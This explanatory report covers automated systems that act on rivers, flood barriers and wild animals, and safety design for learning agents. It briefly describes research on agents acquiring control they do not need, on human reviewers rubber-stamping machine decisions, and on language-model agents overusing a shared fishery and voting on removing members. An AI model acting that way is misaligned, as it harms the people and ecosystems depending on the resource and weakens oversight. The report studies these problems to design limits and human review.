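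The owner has since replaced faulty poles on the line (Valigra (2026), in *Penobscot dam owner replaces faulty poles*), and federal regulators are close to deciding whether to renew the licence. The state has proposed that the operator pay 120,000 dollars towards restoring fisheries (McGuire (2026), in *Maine wants dam operator to pay $120K for Penobscot River fish kills*). Better poles make a shutdown less likely, but they do not protect the fish when one happens. A higher minimum flow would protect them if the gates could deliver it before the shallows drained. The accounts describe an ordinary protective shutdown and a fixed minimum flow, with no learning system.

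### The night the Venice barriers stayed down

MOSE is a row of 78 hinged gates across the three inlets that connect the Venice lagoon to the Adriatic Sea. The gates lie on the seabed until operators raise them against a high tide. In December 2020, the system had been in use for two months and was still in testing. During testing, operators raised the gates only if the forecast tide was at least 130 centimetres above the reference level. According to CNN, almost half of Venice is already under water at that height.

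The tide forecast for Venice on 8 December was 120 centimetres according to the Reuters report in the Daily Sabah (2020), and 125 according to Water News Europe's *Venice flooded again due to failing procedure* (2020). Both figures were below the closing level, so the barriers stayed down. The tide reached 138 centimetres by CNN's account and 145 by Water News Europe's, and the city flooded. The gates can rise within half an hour, but the procedure required a decision 48 hours ahead, partly for the sake of shipping. ANSA's *MOSE raised after miscalculation led to Venice floods* (2020) reports that officials realised too late that the forecast was wrong.

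People made the decision that night by comparing a forecast with a fixed number, and the gates did not operate automatically. The news reports do not describe how the forecasting model worked, so it may have included some statistical learning, but no learning system controlled the barriers.

The procedure used a utility threshold as a decision threshold. People wanted to keep out tides above 130 centimetres, so they waited for a forecast of 130 before raising the barriers. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a forecast of 125 means a 31 per cent chance of a tide above 130, and a forecast of 120 means a 16 per cent chance. By the rule used for the lake alarm, if closing costs a tenth as much as a flood, operators should raise the barriers when the chance of a flood exceeds 10 per cent, which corresponds to forecasts above about 117 centimetres.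 Waiting for a forecast of 130 makes sense only if closing costs half as much as the flood.

Jane Da Mosto, who campaigns for the preservation of Venice, made a similar criticism in *Venice stricken by floods in great barrier grief* (We are here Venice, 2020). She blamed the managers for failing to understand the uncertainty in the forecast and asked why they had not kept staff on standby. That partial step would have been cheap and would have let them decide later, with a better forecast.

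Forecast errors can still cause flooding with a lower closing level. The plan was to close at 110 centimetres once the testing phase ended. Eos points out that a forecast of 105 followed by a tide of 115 would flood the city, and that shopkeepers care most about avoiding such misses. A lower level protects more streets, since a tide of 110 centimetres floods only about 12 per cent of the city, but it also requires closing the lagoon more often.

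### What the closures take from the marshes

The lagoon's salt marshes are low, grassy flats that survive only if they gain height as fast as the sea rises. No river brings them sediment, so they depend on storms, which stir up mud from the lagoon's shallow bottom while the high water carries it over the marsh. In *Marsh resilience to sea-level rise reduced by storm-surge barriers*, Tognin, D'Alpaos and Marani found from field observations that more than 70 per cent of the sediment that settles on the marshes arrives during storm surges. The flood of 8 December probably delivered some sediment to the marshes.

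When the barriers close, the water inside the lagoon stays lower and covers less of the marsh. Tognin, D'Alpaos and colleagues (2021) used their measurements to calculate the effect closures would have had over the same period. Closing the barriers for an average of 70 hours a year, less than 1 per cent of the time, would have reduced the marsh's yearly build-up by roughly 2.5 millimetres. The sea in Venice rose relative to the land at about the same rate over the past century. Over 20 years, the shortfall would add up to about 5 centimetres.

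The 70 per cent was measured, but the 2.5 millimetres was calculated from the measured link between tides and sediment, on the assumption that the link holds when the barriers are in use. *Loss of Geomorphic Diversity in Flood-Regulated Shallow Tidal Embayments* combined field data with a computer model and supports the same conclusion. It found that lower water inside the closed lagoon lets waves stir up even more mud, but hardly any of it settles on the marshes.

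Operators had used the barriers more than 100 times by April 2025, according to *Advancing Our Understanding of Surface Water Temperature Dynamics in Transitional Environments*. The marshes also store carbon. Puppin, Tognin and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Blue carbon assessment in the salt marshes of the Venice Lagoon* that flood regulation may reduce the carbon dioxide the marshes take up each year by more than 30 per cent.

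Tognin and colleagues call for policies that reduce the number of closures. One such policy could count harm to the marshes as part of the cost of closing. In the example above, increasing that cost from a tenth to a fifth of the flood damage changes the forecast at which operators close the barriers from 117 centimetres to about 122. Operators would have raised the barriers under either rule with the 125-centimetre forecast for 8 December, but with the 120-centimetre forecast they would have done so only if they left the marshes out of the cost.

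## Automated action on wild animals

Poisoning an animal can't be undone, whereas operators who close the Venice barriers for a tide that never comes can reopen them within hours. Yet several machines already act on individual wild animals without waiting for a person. Robots have injected starfish on the Great Barrier Reef, boxes in the Australian bush spray poison onto cats, and cameras on towers stop wind turbines when eagles approach. None of these is an RL agent. Like the fish gate and the bear deterrent, they use software only to recognise the animal, and people wrote the rule for the response.

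### How sure a machine should be

Suppose a detector gives a probability *p* that an animal is the intended target. Acting on a real target brings a benefit *B*, and acting on anything else causes a loss *L*. On average, acting is worth *pB − (1 − p)L*, which is more than zero when

*p > L / (L + B)*

If a wrong strike is as bad as a right one is good, the machine should act when the probability that it has the right target is above 50 per cent. If the only likely mistake is to kill a rare native carnivore, and people consider that 19 times as bad as killing one feral cat is good, the threshold rises to 95 per cent. Two reserves with identical devices may therefore need different settings.

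Stopping a wind turbine when there is no eagle loses little. Suppose a stop costs 3 dollars in lost electricity, and a stop for a real eagle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving a bird that people value at 30,000 dollars. A stop for a real eagle is then worth 30 dollars, or 27 dollars after the lost electricity. The threshold for stopping is therefore a 3 / (3 + 27), or 10 per cent, probability that an eagle is present, and the system would be worth running even if most of its stops were mistakes.

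### When the target is rare

Rare targets cause the same problem here as rare collapses did for the lake alarm. Suppose 1,000 animals walk past a poisoning device and 5 of them are feral cats. The device recognises 90 per cent of cats and mistakes 1 per cent of other animals for cats. On average it fires at 4.5 cats and about 10 other animals. About 69 per cent of its firings therefore hit the wrong animal, even though 99 per cent of its decisions are correct.

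With 50 cats among the 1,000 animals, only 17 per cent of firings would be wrong. As a control programme makes cats scarcer, a growing share of the same device's firings hits other animals, so the initial threshold may no longer be right by the end of the year.

If 5 in every 1,000 animals are cats, the false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 4,200 to keep wrong firings to one in 20. If the device lets *n* other animals pass without firing, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it meets the required rate, the device would have to let about 12,600 other animals pass without a false alarm.

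### Robots that inject starfish

Crown-of-thorns starfish eat coral and account for around 40 per cent of the Great Barrier Reef's total loss of coral cover, according to Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish*. COTSbot, a robot weighing about 30 kilograms built at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), uses an arm to inject bile salts into starfish that its software recognises in camera images. It is designed to search for up to eight hours and deliver more than 200 lethal shots, according to QUT's *COTSbot eliminating invasive reef species*.

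ASME's *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish* reports that an early program by the roboticist Matthew Dunbabin looked for the starfish's spiky texture and reached only about 65 per cent accuracy, partly because some corals are spiky too. Killing a starfish then meant injecting each of its 20 or so arms, so the plan was for the robot to report locations and for divers to give the injections. The later COTSbot used machine learning, and Feras Dayoub, who worked on it, told Cosmos that its detection rate was "outstanding". Even an excellent detection rate on images would not be enough to calculate the share of injections that go into something other than a starfish, because that share also depends on how common starfish are along the robot's path.

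In the first reef trials, people watched through the robot's cameras and approved each injection beforehand. The researchers then let the robot inject by itself while they monitored it. The approval stage gave them a record of the robot's errors before it could act on its own. A mistaken injection probably matters less on a reef than on land, since it might injure a single coral or other animal and waste one of the 200 doses.

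RangerBot, COTSbot's successor, navigates by vision alone. QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species* lists starfish control among its jobs, along with monitoring coral bleaching and water quality. Chapman and colleagues opened their 2022 paper with COTSbot as an example, calling it "a front line of defense" against the starfish, but they did not study its deployment. The developers' accounts describe trials and plans to scale up. Dunbabin told ASME that the aim was to extend existing control, not replace it, and human divers still do the routine culling.

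### Felixers and feral cats

A Felixer is a box that stands beside a path and sprays a measured dose of poison onto a passing cat, which swallows it while grooming. Sensors and software are used to identify targets. The poison, 1080, resembles a compound in some native plants, so many Australian animals tolerate it better than cats and foxes do. This makes some mistakes less harmful, but it does not protect pets, and a sensor that recognises cats by shape cannot distinguish a pet cat from a feral one.

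People can veto a firing only beforehand, by choosing where to place the device and whether it sprays poison or just takes photographs; nobody approves each firing. Rickards, Read and colleagues tested the device in a non-lethal setting around Tasmanian devils and quolls, native carnivores that overlap with cats in size, habitat and behaviour. They recorded 4,376 passes by identifiable animals, including 528 by devils, 507 by spotted-tailed quolls and 154 by eastern quolls. In lethal mode, each percentage point of error on those three species would have meant about 12 poisonings. Even if the device had made no errors on the 528 devil passes, its true error rate for devils could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent.

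Western Australia's Department of Biodiversity, Conservation and Attractions took similar care. Its *Felixer trials in the southern jarrah forest* (2023) describes a three-year study in which researchers tested the device on numbats, which are small striped marsupials, in pens. They then ran it in the forest in photo-only mode before loading any poison.

Felixers fail to fire at many of the cats they encounter. On Kangaroo Island, six Felixers fired at 13 of 20 feral cats, according to Landscape South Australia's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete*. In a 30-month trial in the Strzelecki Desert, the devices fired at 20 to 44 per cent of the cats that passed in front of them.

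A device that misses a cat usually gets another chance, because the cat may come back. If the device fires at 30 per cent of passes and each pass is independent, it will fire at 83 per cent of cats within five passes. But mistakes also accumulate, as they did with daily checks of a safe lake, and a native animal may walk past every night. Real passes are not independent, since the sensors may misidentify an animal with an unusual shape or gait repeatedly or never. Still, a designer should choose a strict threshold if missing a cat on a given night is acceptable.

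Some trials have measured more than how often the devices fire. *Felixer, the grooming trap, works to control feral cats* (2020), published in *Wildlife Research*, reports that 20 devices killed cats in a fenced 2,600-hectare paddock in South Australia over six weeks and easily distinguished them from other animals. The fence helped by keeping new cats out. In the jarrah forest, DBCA concluded that controlling cats across about 14,000 hectares would need long-term deployment, since new cats may quickly replace those killed. At the density of the South Australian trial, an area of that size would need about 108 devices. DBCA also lists human interference as a constraint on where the devices can be placed.

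Felixers are further along than the starfish robots. Agencies have used Felixers with live poison in several Australian states. Kangaroo Island's managers included them in an eradication programme, though the managers said they would also need other methods.

### Cameras that stop wind turbines

IdentiFlight protects animals instead of killing them. Each unit is a tower with eight fixed cameras that spot moving objects and a steerable pair that measures distance and takes close-up pictures. Software classifies each bird as an eagle or not and tracks its path. Duke Energy, an early customer, had agreed to reduce eagle collisions in Wyoming after the US Department of Justice prosecuted it.

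The Wyoming rule used two imaginary cylinders around every turbine. The turbine stopped whenever the software was at least 90 per cent confident that a bird within 150 metres was an eagle. Between 150 and 350 metres, it stopped only if the bird's speed and direction put it within 10 seconds (later 15) of a collision. Beyond 350 metres, the turbine kept turning. The operator chooses these numbers in advance, and no person approves each stop.

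McClure, Martinson and Allison (2018), in *Automated monitoring for birds in flight*, compared four camera units with four experienced human observers at the same site. The cameras recorded 7,182 birds within a kilometre, and the observers saw 17 per cent of them. Biologists then judged photographs of birds that both the cameras and the observers had detected. The software had failed to identify 9 of 149 eagles (6 per cent) and had labelled 287 of 1,013 other birds as eagles (28 per cent). The observers failed to identify 31 per cent of the eagles but labelled only 2 per cent of the other birds as eagles. The software's false alarms were partly deliberate, because its makers had programmed it to call a doubtful bird an eagle, according to REWI's *Identiflight Result Summary* (2018).

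When a protected species is rare, a system that classifies most images correctly can still issue most of its orders for other animals. Duerr, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines*, recorded the turbine stops that IdentiFlight ordered over a year at one California wind farm, without carrying them out. The software correctly classified 77 per cent of eagle images and 85 per cent of other images, but it issued 5,439 orders for other birds and objects, mostly ravens, and only 850 for eagles. A winter survey had found ravens more than 140 times as common as golden eagles in the region's deserts.

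Each of those orders required a confidence above 89 per cent, but only 14 per cent were for eagles. As with the tipping-point classifiers, the confidence score was not the probability required in the formula, so someone has to check it against real birds at each site.

The false alarms would have caused little downtime, though. All the orders together would have stopped the 21 turbines for a total of 355 turbine-hours, or about 0.2 per cent of the year, and caused some wear from stopping and restarting. With the invented figures used earlier, a 14 per cent share of eagles would be just enough to justify the stops. Most of the eagles were also in no immediate danger. Only 13 of the 850 orders were for eagles that entered the space swept by the blades, and another 73 were for eagles that came within 100 metres of it.

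The software changed several times during the year, and the two kinds of error usually moved in opposite directions.

| Version | Eagle images missed | Other images called eagles |
|---|---|---|
| Original, based on size, colour and shape | 9% | 15% |
| First neural network | 31% | 4% |
| Same network, oily film on the lenses | 35% | 9% |
| Clean lenses, older method able to override the network | 16% | 23% |
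| Upgraded network, no override | 10% | 16% |

After the engineers trained the first network to stop mistaking ravens for eagles, it missed three times as many eagles. After a year of changes, the system was slightly worse than the original on both measures. An operator who had last tested it in June would have misjudged its performance by October.

The software also has to recognise an eagle early enough for the turbine to slow down. The Californian turbines took about 60 seconds to do so, compared with as little as 20 in Wyoming. An eagle flying at 15 metres per second covers 900 metres in a minute, but in the 2018 test the software classified half of the eagles at less than 793 metres.

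### Did eagle deaths fall?

*Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2021) compared carcass counts from before and after the system started at the Wyoming site with counts from the same periods at a wind farm 15 kilometres away that did not have it. After adjustment for carcasses that searchers missed, estimated deaths fell by 63 per cent at the Wyoming site and rose by 113 per cent at the other. Relative to the site without the system, deaths fell by an estimated 82 per cent, with a range of 75 to 89.

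Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, found both the size and the precision of this result implausible. They listed four errors:

- The study compared a four-year average with a single later year and ignored how much deaths vary from year to year.
- One treated site in one year cannot establish a cause.
- The calculation assumed that deaths at the treated site would otherwise have risen exactly as they did next door, and the size of that rise depended heavily on the date chosen to separate "before" from "after".
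- The analysis left out 7 of 42 reported deaths without a clear reason.

Their corrected estimate was a 50 per cent reduction, with a range from an 89 per cent reduction to a 159 per cent increase. They accepted that automated stopping has obvious potential, but wanted several more years of data from several places.

The original team replied in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations* (2023). It had followed criteria given in the first paper when it excluded the seven carcasses, which people had found by chance or outside the search areas. It had also fixed the dividing date in advance. The team argued that the critics demanded more replication than their own recent work provided, ignored the untreated site, and added unsuitable data. When the team restored the untreated site and the original date, the critics' method again produced results that supported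 the system.

By then the team had published a stronger analysis, *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (2022). It excluded the installation period, compared 66 identical turbines at each site, added data from 2020 and estimated the underlying death rate instead of the number of deaths. It also used carcass-counting software that Huso and Dalthorp had helped write.

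| | Carcasses before (4 years) | Carcasses after (about 16 months) | Estimated deaths a year, before | Estimated deaths a year, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With IdentiFlight | 18 | 2 | 4.48 | 1.54 |
| Without | 7 | 4 | 1.84 | 3.92 |

Deaths at the untreated site roughly doubled, so the calculation assumes that deaths at the treated site would have risen from 4.48 to about 9.5 a year without treatment. The figure of 1.54 is about 85 per cent lower than that, with a range of 12 to 100 per cent. The team conceded that its 2021 ranges had been too narrow.

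The new estimate still depends on very few birds. If searchers had found two eagles at the untreated site instead of four, the same calculation would give a reduction of roughly 68 per cent. Without any comparison site, the fall from 18 carcasses in four years to 2 in 16 months is suggestive but not conclusive. If the risk had not changed, searchers would have expected to find about six carcasses in 16 months, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 7 per cent of the time. That probability would be higher if deaths varied from year to year by more than chance alone would produce.

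The system probably reduced deaths at this site. Both sides' central estimates are reductions of at least half. The 2022 paper answers the complaint about precision but not the one about replication, since results from one wind farm with little more than a year of full operation cannot show how well the cameras would work elsewhere. Changes in prey or carrion could also have moved eagles from one site to the other, and McClure and colleagues had no data to rule that out.

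### IdentiFlight in Tasmania

Cattle Hill, a Tasmanian wind farm with 48 turbines, was the first in Australia to install the IdentiFlight bird detection system. The wedge-tailed eagles there looked so different from American eagles that the developers had to train a new neural network, and collecting the pictures took about four months. Rogers (2022) reports in *Assessment of effectiveness of the IdentiFlight® avian detection system*, written for the operator, that there were too few pictures of white-bellied sea eagles, so the system treated any bird with a similar wingspan as an eagle. Turbines therefore also stopped for cormorants and black swans, which was a sensible tradeoff to protect a species the network had not been trained to recognise.

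RenewEconomy earlier reported about 400 stops a day, each lasting slightly over two minutes, or about 1.3 per cent of turbine time in total. The operator has since reduced the loss to below 1 per cent.

In 2025 a manager at the operator of the Cattle Hill wind farm said that no eagle had died there for more than a year and a half. RenewEconomy's *Wind farm bird protection continues to cut eagle deaths* now carries a correction, because a turbine had killed a wedge-tailed eagle in October 2024. *Annual Compliance Report 2025* (Bembrick, 2025) lists that death as the site's ninth such incident. Cattle Hill has run the cameras since its turbines first turned, so without an earlier period for comparison, the count cannot show how many eagles the system saved. Trees blocked the cameras' view from some towers, and the operator has added a unit 30 metres up to see over them.

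The technology is nonetheless spreading. By mid-2025 its developer counted more than 500 proposed units in over 35 projects on the Australian mainland.

### The right animal and a healthier ecosystem

An automated system can identify its targets correctly every time and still do the ecosystem little good. Other cats may replace those it kills, starfish may arrive faster than a robot can inject them, and removing cats may let rabbit numbers rise, as some researchers believe happened on Macquarie Island.

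The trials measured different steps toward a conservation benefit. Rickards and colleagues tested identification, as did the 2018 IdentiFlight study. The Kangaroo Island figures are counts of firings, and the South Australian trial measured the effect on cats. DBCA writes that Felixers could significantly improve the conservation of threatened species if managers combine them with other measures, but this is a forecast. Only the Wyoming studies compared deaths of the protected species with and without the machine, and they did not measure whether the eagle population grew.

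Measuring the last step would take longer but is not technically difficult. Managers could put Felixers in a randomly chosen half of a set of similar reserves and count the native mammals in all of them for several breeding seasons. Without such a comparison, a designer has no good figure for *B* and must base the confidence threshold on a guess about the value of killing each cat.

### Cyanide ejectors

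People left lethal devices unattended in the wild long before such devices had cameras. The M-44 is a baited tube set in the ground that shoots sodium cyanide into the mouth of whatever tugs at it. Wildlife Services, a branch of the US Department of Agriculture, used it against coyotes. It has no detector or AI, so only the scent of the bait and the location of the device determine what it poisons.

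In February 2017, an M-44 cyanide device meant for coyotes killed a wolf in Oregon. The following month, 14-year-old Canyon Mansfield touched one near his home outside Pocatello, Idaho. The cyanide killed his dog and put him in hospital. The device stood on public land, although Wildlife Services, the federal agency that placed it, had said months earlier that it had stopped using M-44s on such land in Idaho. The government later admitted negligence and paid the family $38,500. In 2023, the Bureau of Land Management banned the devices from the land it manages.

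A good detector would probably have protected the boy, but it might not have protected the dog, which looks much more like a coyote. It also would not have corrected the earlier mistake, which was that an employee put the device somewhere it should not have been. A satellite receiver could keep a device locked outside an approved area if someone had entered the right boundaries.

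## Setting limits, fallbacks and human approval

Many of the limits that designers can put on a trained agent don't depend on what the agent has learned. For example, a satellite lock that disarms a poison device outside its approved area works even if the device is bad at recognising coyotes. In *Artificial Agency as a New Force in Global Environmental Change*, the ecologist Matthias Rillig (2026) lists several safeguards for agents that affect ecosystems: no-go areas, tests in simulation before use, a gatekeeper that checks actions while the agent runs, and audits afterwards. Rillig offers these as a viewpoint, not as tested methods, and support for them still comes mostly from simpler automation, simulations and arithmetic.

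### Limits on each action

The simplest limit is a line of code between the agent and the gate. Suppose an agent that controls a river requests a release of *a*, and yesterday's release was *u*. If regulators allow changes of 10 per cent a day, the code sends the gate

*release = min(max(a, 0.9u, lowest), 1.1u, highest)*

where *lowest* and *highest* are fixed bounds. For the reservoir agent that wanted to cut its release from 40 cubic metres per second to 10 after a storm missed, the gate would release 36.

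Limiting increases and decreases to the same rate can be dangerous. A dam operator may have to increase a release quickly to keep water from going over the top of the dam, but reduce it slowly to protect the fish downstream. In a fishery, cuts may have to be fast. If a quota of 100 tonnes could fall by no more than 20 per cent a year, it would still be about 33 tonnes after five years, and the stock might not last that long. The limit for a fishery should therefore restrict only quota increases and leave the agent free to close the fishery.

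Designers should also train the agent with the limits in place. The agent that protected a simulated ecosystem near its tipping point could safely wait because it could make a large cut at the last moment. If someone added a rate limit after training, the agent would still wait, and its cut would be too small.

Limits on single actions don't prevent harm that builds up over many permitted steps. For example, an agent that lowers a reservoir by a permitted amount every day can eventually empty it.

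### Constraints on expected harm

To limit the total, the designer keeps a second score, *c*, for harm, alongside the reward *r*. People then set a budget *d* for the harm:

*maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d*

Here *E* means the average over random events, and *γ* is the share of a reward's or harm's value that remains after each year of delay. RL researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. In the hypothetical wetland, *c* could be 1 in any year when the species occupies fewer than 30 per cent of its patches, and 0 otherwise. With no discounting and a budget of 1 over 20 years, the agent is allowed an average of at most one such year in that period.

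A common training method puts a price *λ* on harm. The agent maximises *r − λc*, and after each batch of simulated runs the program adjusts the price:

*new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − d))*

*C* is the average harm in the batch, and *η* controls how fast the penalty weight changes. If the runs average three bad years, the weight rises and the agent becomes more careful. People choose how much harm to allow, whereas with an ordinary penalty they choose the weight and find out afterwards how much harm it allows. The amount of harm is probably easier to discuss in a workshop.

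A limit on the average number of bad years can still allow a species to die out, though. One policy might cause one bad year in every 20-year run. Another might cause none in 19 runs out of 20, but 20 bad years in the remaining run because the species has died out. Both average one bad year per run. Where the harm is irreversible, the designer should limit the probability that it ever happens, for example to 1 per cent. A policy that meets either kind of limit in the simulator can still break it in the real wetland if the simulator uses the wrong growth rate.

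### Separate sensors and a safe state

Even a well-chosen limit fails if the reading behind it is wrong, as happened at Taum Sauk. A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. If each of two sensors misses a dangerous level once in 100 times and their failures are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 times. But if a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as a loose pipe or a power cut, both miss it about once in 900 times. A fishery agent could check a stock estimate based on catches against a survey by a research ship.

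The designer also has to decide in advance what the system does when its sensors disagree. Averaging the readings lets a broken sensor pull the result towards its error. A pump controller should use the higher water level, and an agent that sets fishing quotas should use the lower estimate of the fish stock. Either system should alert a person when the readings are far apart.

The system needs a safe state to fall back on when the agent or its sensors fail completely. For a poison device, this means not firing. A dam must hold a particular flow that engineers have tested against the riverbed and the season, because closing the gates strands fish and opening them may flood a town. For a fishery, a better fallback than repeating last year's quota, which is unsafe if the fish are declining, might be to cut the quota by a fifth for every year without a survey. This would also give the fishing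 industry a reason to want the survey done.

### Trials beside human managers

A new agent can begin by recording what it would have done while managers make the decisions, as one Californian wind farm did with its eagle cameras. Next, a person approves each action. After that, the agent acts alone within narrow limits, which its operators widen only if its record justifies doing so.

A system that makes one decision a year takes a very long time to build a convincing record. Ten years without a serious mistake would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 26 per cent a year, at 95 per cent confidence. Thirty similar lakes would give 300 decisions in the same period and lower that figure to about 1 per cent, if mistakes in different lakes are independent. They may not be, because one bad assumption in the simulator could cause the same mistake in every lake.

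Before the trial starts, operators should write down what would make them withdraw the agent and name the person who will do it. Sensible triggers include conditions outside the range covered in training and repeated prediction errors. For example, if the agent gives a 90 per cent range for next year's stock, the trigger could be two misses in a row. An agent with accurate ranges would still have about a one in six chance of setting off this trigger within 20 years. That risk of a false alarm is tolerable if managers can take over easily, but they may lose the skill if the agent always does the work. They could maintain the skill by running the system themselves for part of each year.

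### Penalties for side effects

The limits so far cover only harms that someone thought of. Between 2018 and 2020, AI researchers proposed more general penalties that would discourage an agent from disturbing things that aren't part of its reward.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018. It penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been under some baseline, such as the agent doing nothing. Let *R(x, y)* be *γ* to the power of the number of steps needed to get from state *x* to state *y*, or zero if *y* is out of reach. The penalty is

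*average over all y of max(0, R(baseline, y) − R(now, y))*

Suppose *γ* is 0.9 a year, and consider only the state "full wetland with the species present", which the baseline wetland is already in. If the agent drains the wetland and recovery takes two years, the penalty is 1 − 0.81, or 0.19. If recovery takes 45 years, the penalty is 0.99. If the species dies out for good, the penalty is 1, so the agent would treat very slow recovery almost like extinction.

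Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. It gives the agent a set of extra goals and measures how much each action changes its ability to achieve them:

*penalty = average over i of |Qᵢ(x, a) − Qᵢ(x, nothing)|*

*Qᵢ* is the total reward the agent could still earn on extra goal *i* after taking action *a* or doing nothing in state *x*. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it also discourages the agent from acquiring control it doesn't need, such as over a neighbour's sluice.

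In 2020, Turner's group found that penalizing an agent for side effects reduced damage in SafeLife, a game with growing patterns of cells. Krakovna's group proposed rewarding an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. A 2021 review by David Lindner and colleagues focused on the choices left to the designer, including the baseline for measuring side effects and the strength of the penalty. In 2022, Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggested that an agent instead consider the future welfare of others in its environment. These researchers worked mainly with small grids and games, so their results give little idea of how the penalties would perform in a forest.

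### When doing nothing is a bad baseline

An inaction baseline makes sense for a household robot, because furniture stays where it is if the robot does nothing. Ecosystems change even when an agent does nothing, and many depend on continuing human work. The table shows the penalty an agent would receive in three invented cases if it were based only on the difference in the number of birds.

| What the agent does | Penalty against doing nothing | Penalty against today's number |
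|---|---|---|
| Holds a population at 1,000 that would have fallen to 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Stops winter feeding, so that 1,000 birds fall to 600 | 0 | 400 |
| Prevents 600 birds from recovering naturally to 1,000 after a fire | 400 | 0 |

The inaction baseline gives a sensible result only in the last case, the natural recovery. It penalises the rescue and doesn't penalise the agent for ending the feeding. Relative reachability would not penalise the rescue, because it counts only losses, but it also would not penalise the agent for letting the decline continue. Using today's number as the baseline works in the first two cases but gives the agent a reason to block a natural recovery.

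For a managed site, "continue the existing programme" is often a better baseline. With that baseline, an agent on Macquarie Island would have had to account for ending the rabbit virus releases. But the baseline also penalises changes to bad programmes, such as putting out every mild fire. Designers should therefore include known declines in the reward and use the penalty only for effects nobody has listed.

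### When to ask a person

Referring a decision to a person is worthwhile if the person corrects enough mistakes to justify the delay. Suppose the program is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong decision costs *L*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of wrong decisions but also spoils a share *s* of right ones. If review and delay together cost *D*, referral is worthwhile when

*[pc − (1 − p)s] × L > D*

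The table assumes that a wrong decision costs 1 million dollars.

| Case | *p* | *c* | *s* | Cost of review and delay (dollars) | Net gain from referral (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine decision | 10% | 50% | 5% | 20,000 | −15,000 |
| Routine, reviewer sees only the program's data | 10% | 10% | 5% | 20,000 | −55,000 |
| Routine, reviewer also has reports from fishing crews | 10% | 80% | 2% | 20,000 | 42,000 |
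| Doubtful decision | 40% | 50% | 5% | 20,000 | 150,000 |
| Doubtful decision in an emergency | 40% | 50% | 5% | 300,000 | −130,000 |

A reviewer who has information the program lacks, such as knowledge of the local politics that Chapman and colleagues mention, can be worth consulting even on routine decisions. Without such information, the reviewer can easily make things worse. In an emergency, the system should carry out a response that people agreed on beforehand and call someone at the same time.

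The program also has to detect when its decisions are uncertain, so its stated confidence needs the same checks as an eagle camera's. Some decisions should go to people however accurate the program is. For instance, the program cannot be more accurate than the public about whether to accept a higher risk to red knots in return for more bait.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

If a program is right 99 times out of 100, a reviewer who approves everything it proposes will be right just as often. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. When a reviewer approves everything, *c* and *s* in the formula above both fall to zero, so the review adds only cost and delay. It may also make everyone else less careful, because they believe someone is checking. People can fall into the same habit without a machine. The managers of the Dragon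 Bravo Fire reaffirmed their own plan in much the same way.

An agency can measure how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations by planting some among the real ones and making sure no one can carry them out. If a reviewer catches 5 of 20, *c* is about 25 per cent, although with so few tests the true figure could be from 9 to 49 per cent. It would also help to ask reviewers to write down their own quota before they see the program's. If a reviewer doesn't respond to a proposal for an irreversible action, that should count as a refusal.

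### Language models that share a fishery

A fishery could have several AI agents, perhaps one for each company, and good limits on each would not guarantee that they share the fish sensibly. Researchers study this problem mostly with language models, the programs behind chatbots, because these models can negotiate in plain language.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim. In its fishing version, five copies of a model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. Each copy can take 10 tons a month forever, but if each takes 12, the lake is empty in the third month. A run succeeds if the fish last for 12 months. A second version replaces the fish with pasture, and a third replaces them with clean water.

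*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) used a similar renewable pool, but of money, with four agents. In some versions, one agent chose after seeing what the others had taken. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used the lake again, with eight newer models. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until its sustainable catch is 28 units a round, while the five agents need 35 to survive.

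| Test | Runs that failed before the end |
|---|---|
| GovSim, best model (GPT-4o), all three resources | 47% |
| GovSim, 8 of the 13 models in the main comparison | 100% |
| Borah, GPT-5, four equal agents | 0% |
| Borah, GPT-5, one agent chooses last, with a cap on its share | 0% |
| Borah, GPT-5, one agent chooses last, without a cap | 100% |
| Rehm, eight models, plentiful fish | 27.5% |
| Rehm, eight models, too few fish for everyone | 80% |

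Borah's results for GPT-5 are a good argument for hard limits on actions, although each result comes from only five runs. The cap was not enough for GPT-4o-mini, which failed in every run where one agent chose last, with or without the cap.

Cooperation was also fragile in GovSim. When a greedy newcomer joined an established group of GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. Preventing the agents from talking increased overuse by 22 per cent. A reminder of what happens if everyone takes too much extended survival by four months on average, but it also included the sustainable amount, so it may have helped partly because the agents didn't have to calculate that amount themselves.

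Rehm let the agents write their own laws as short programs and vote on them after a test run. With plentiful fish, the share of runs in which every agent survived to the end rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent, but this could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. With too few fish, it rose only from zero to 2.5 per cent. The agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest and then voted the proposal down.

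Support for such a law depended heavily on how the ballot presented it. In a controlled replay, 8 per cent of votes favoured a removal when the preview named the victim, compared with 55 per cent when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects. Showing voters the full code did not close the gap. These voters were language models, but a person approving a fishing policy could be similarly misled by a preview that shows only this year's quota. That person should also see what the policy would do to a nearly collapsed stock.

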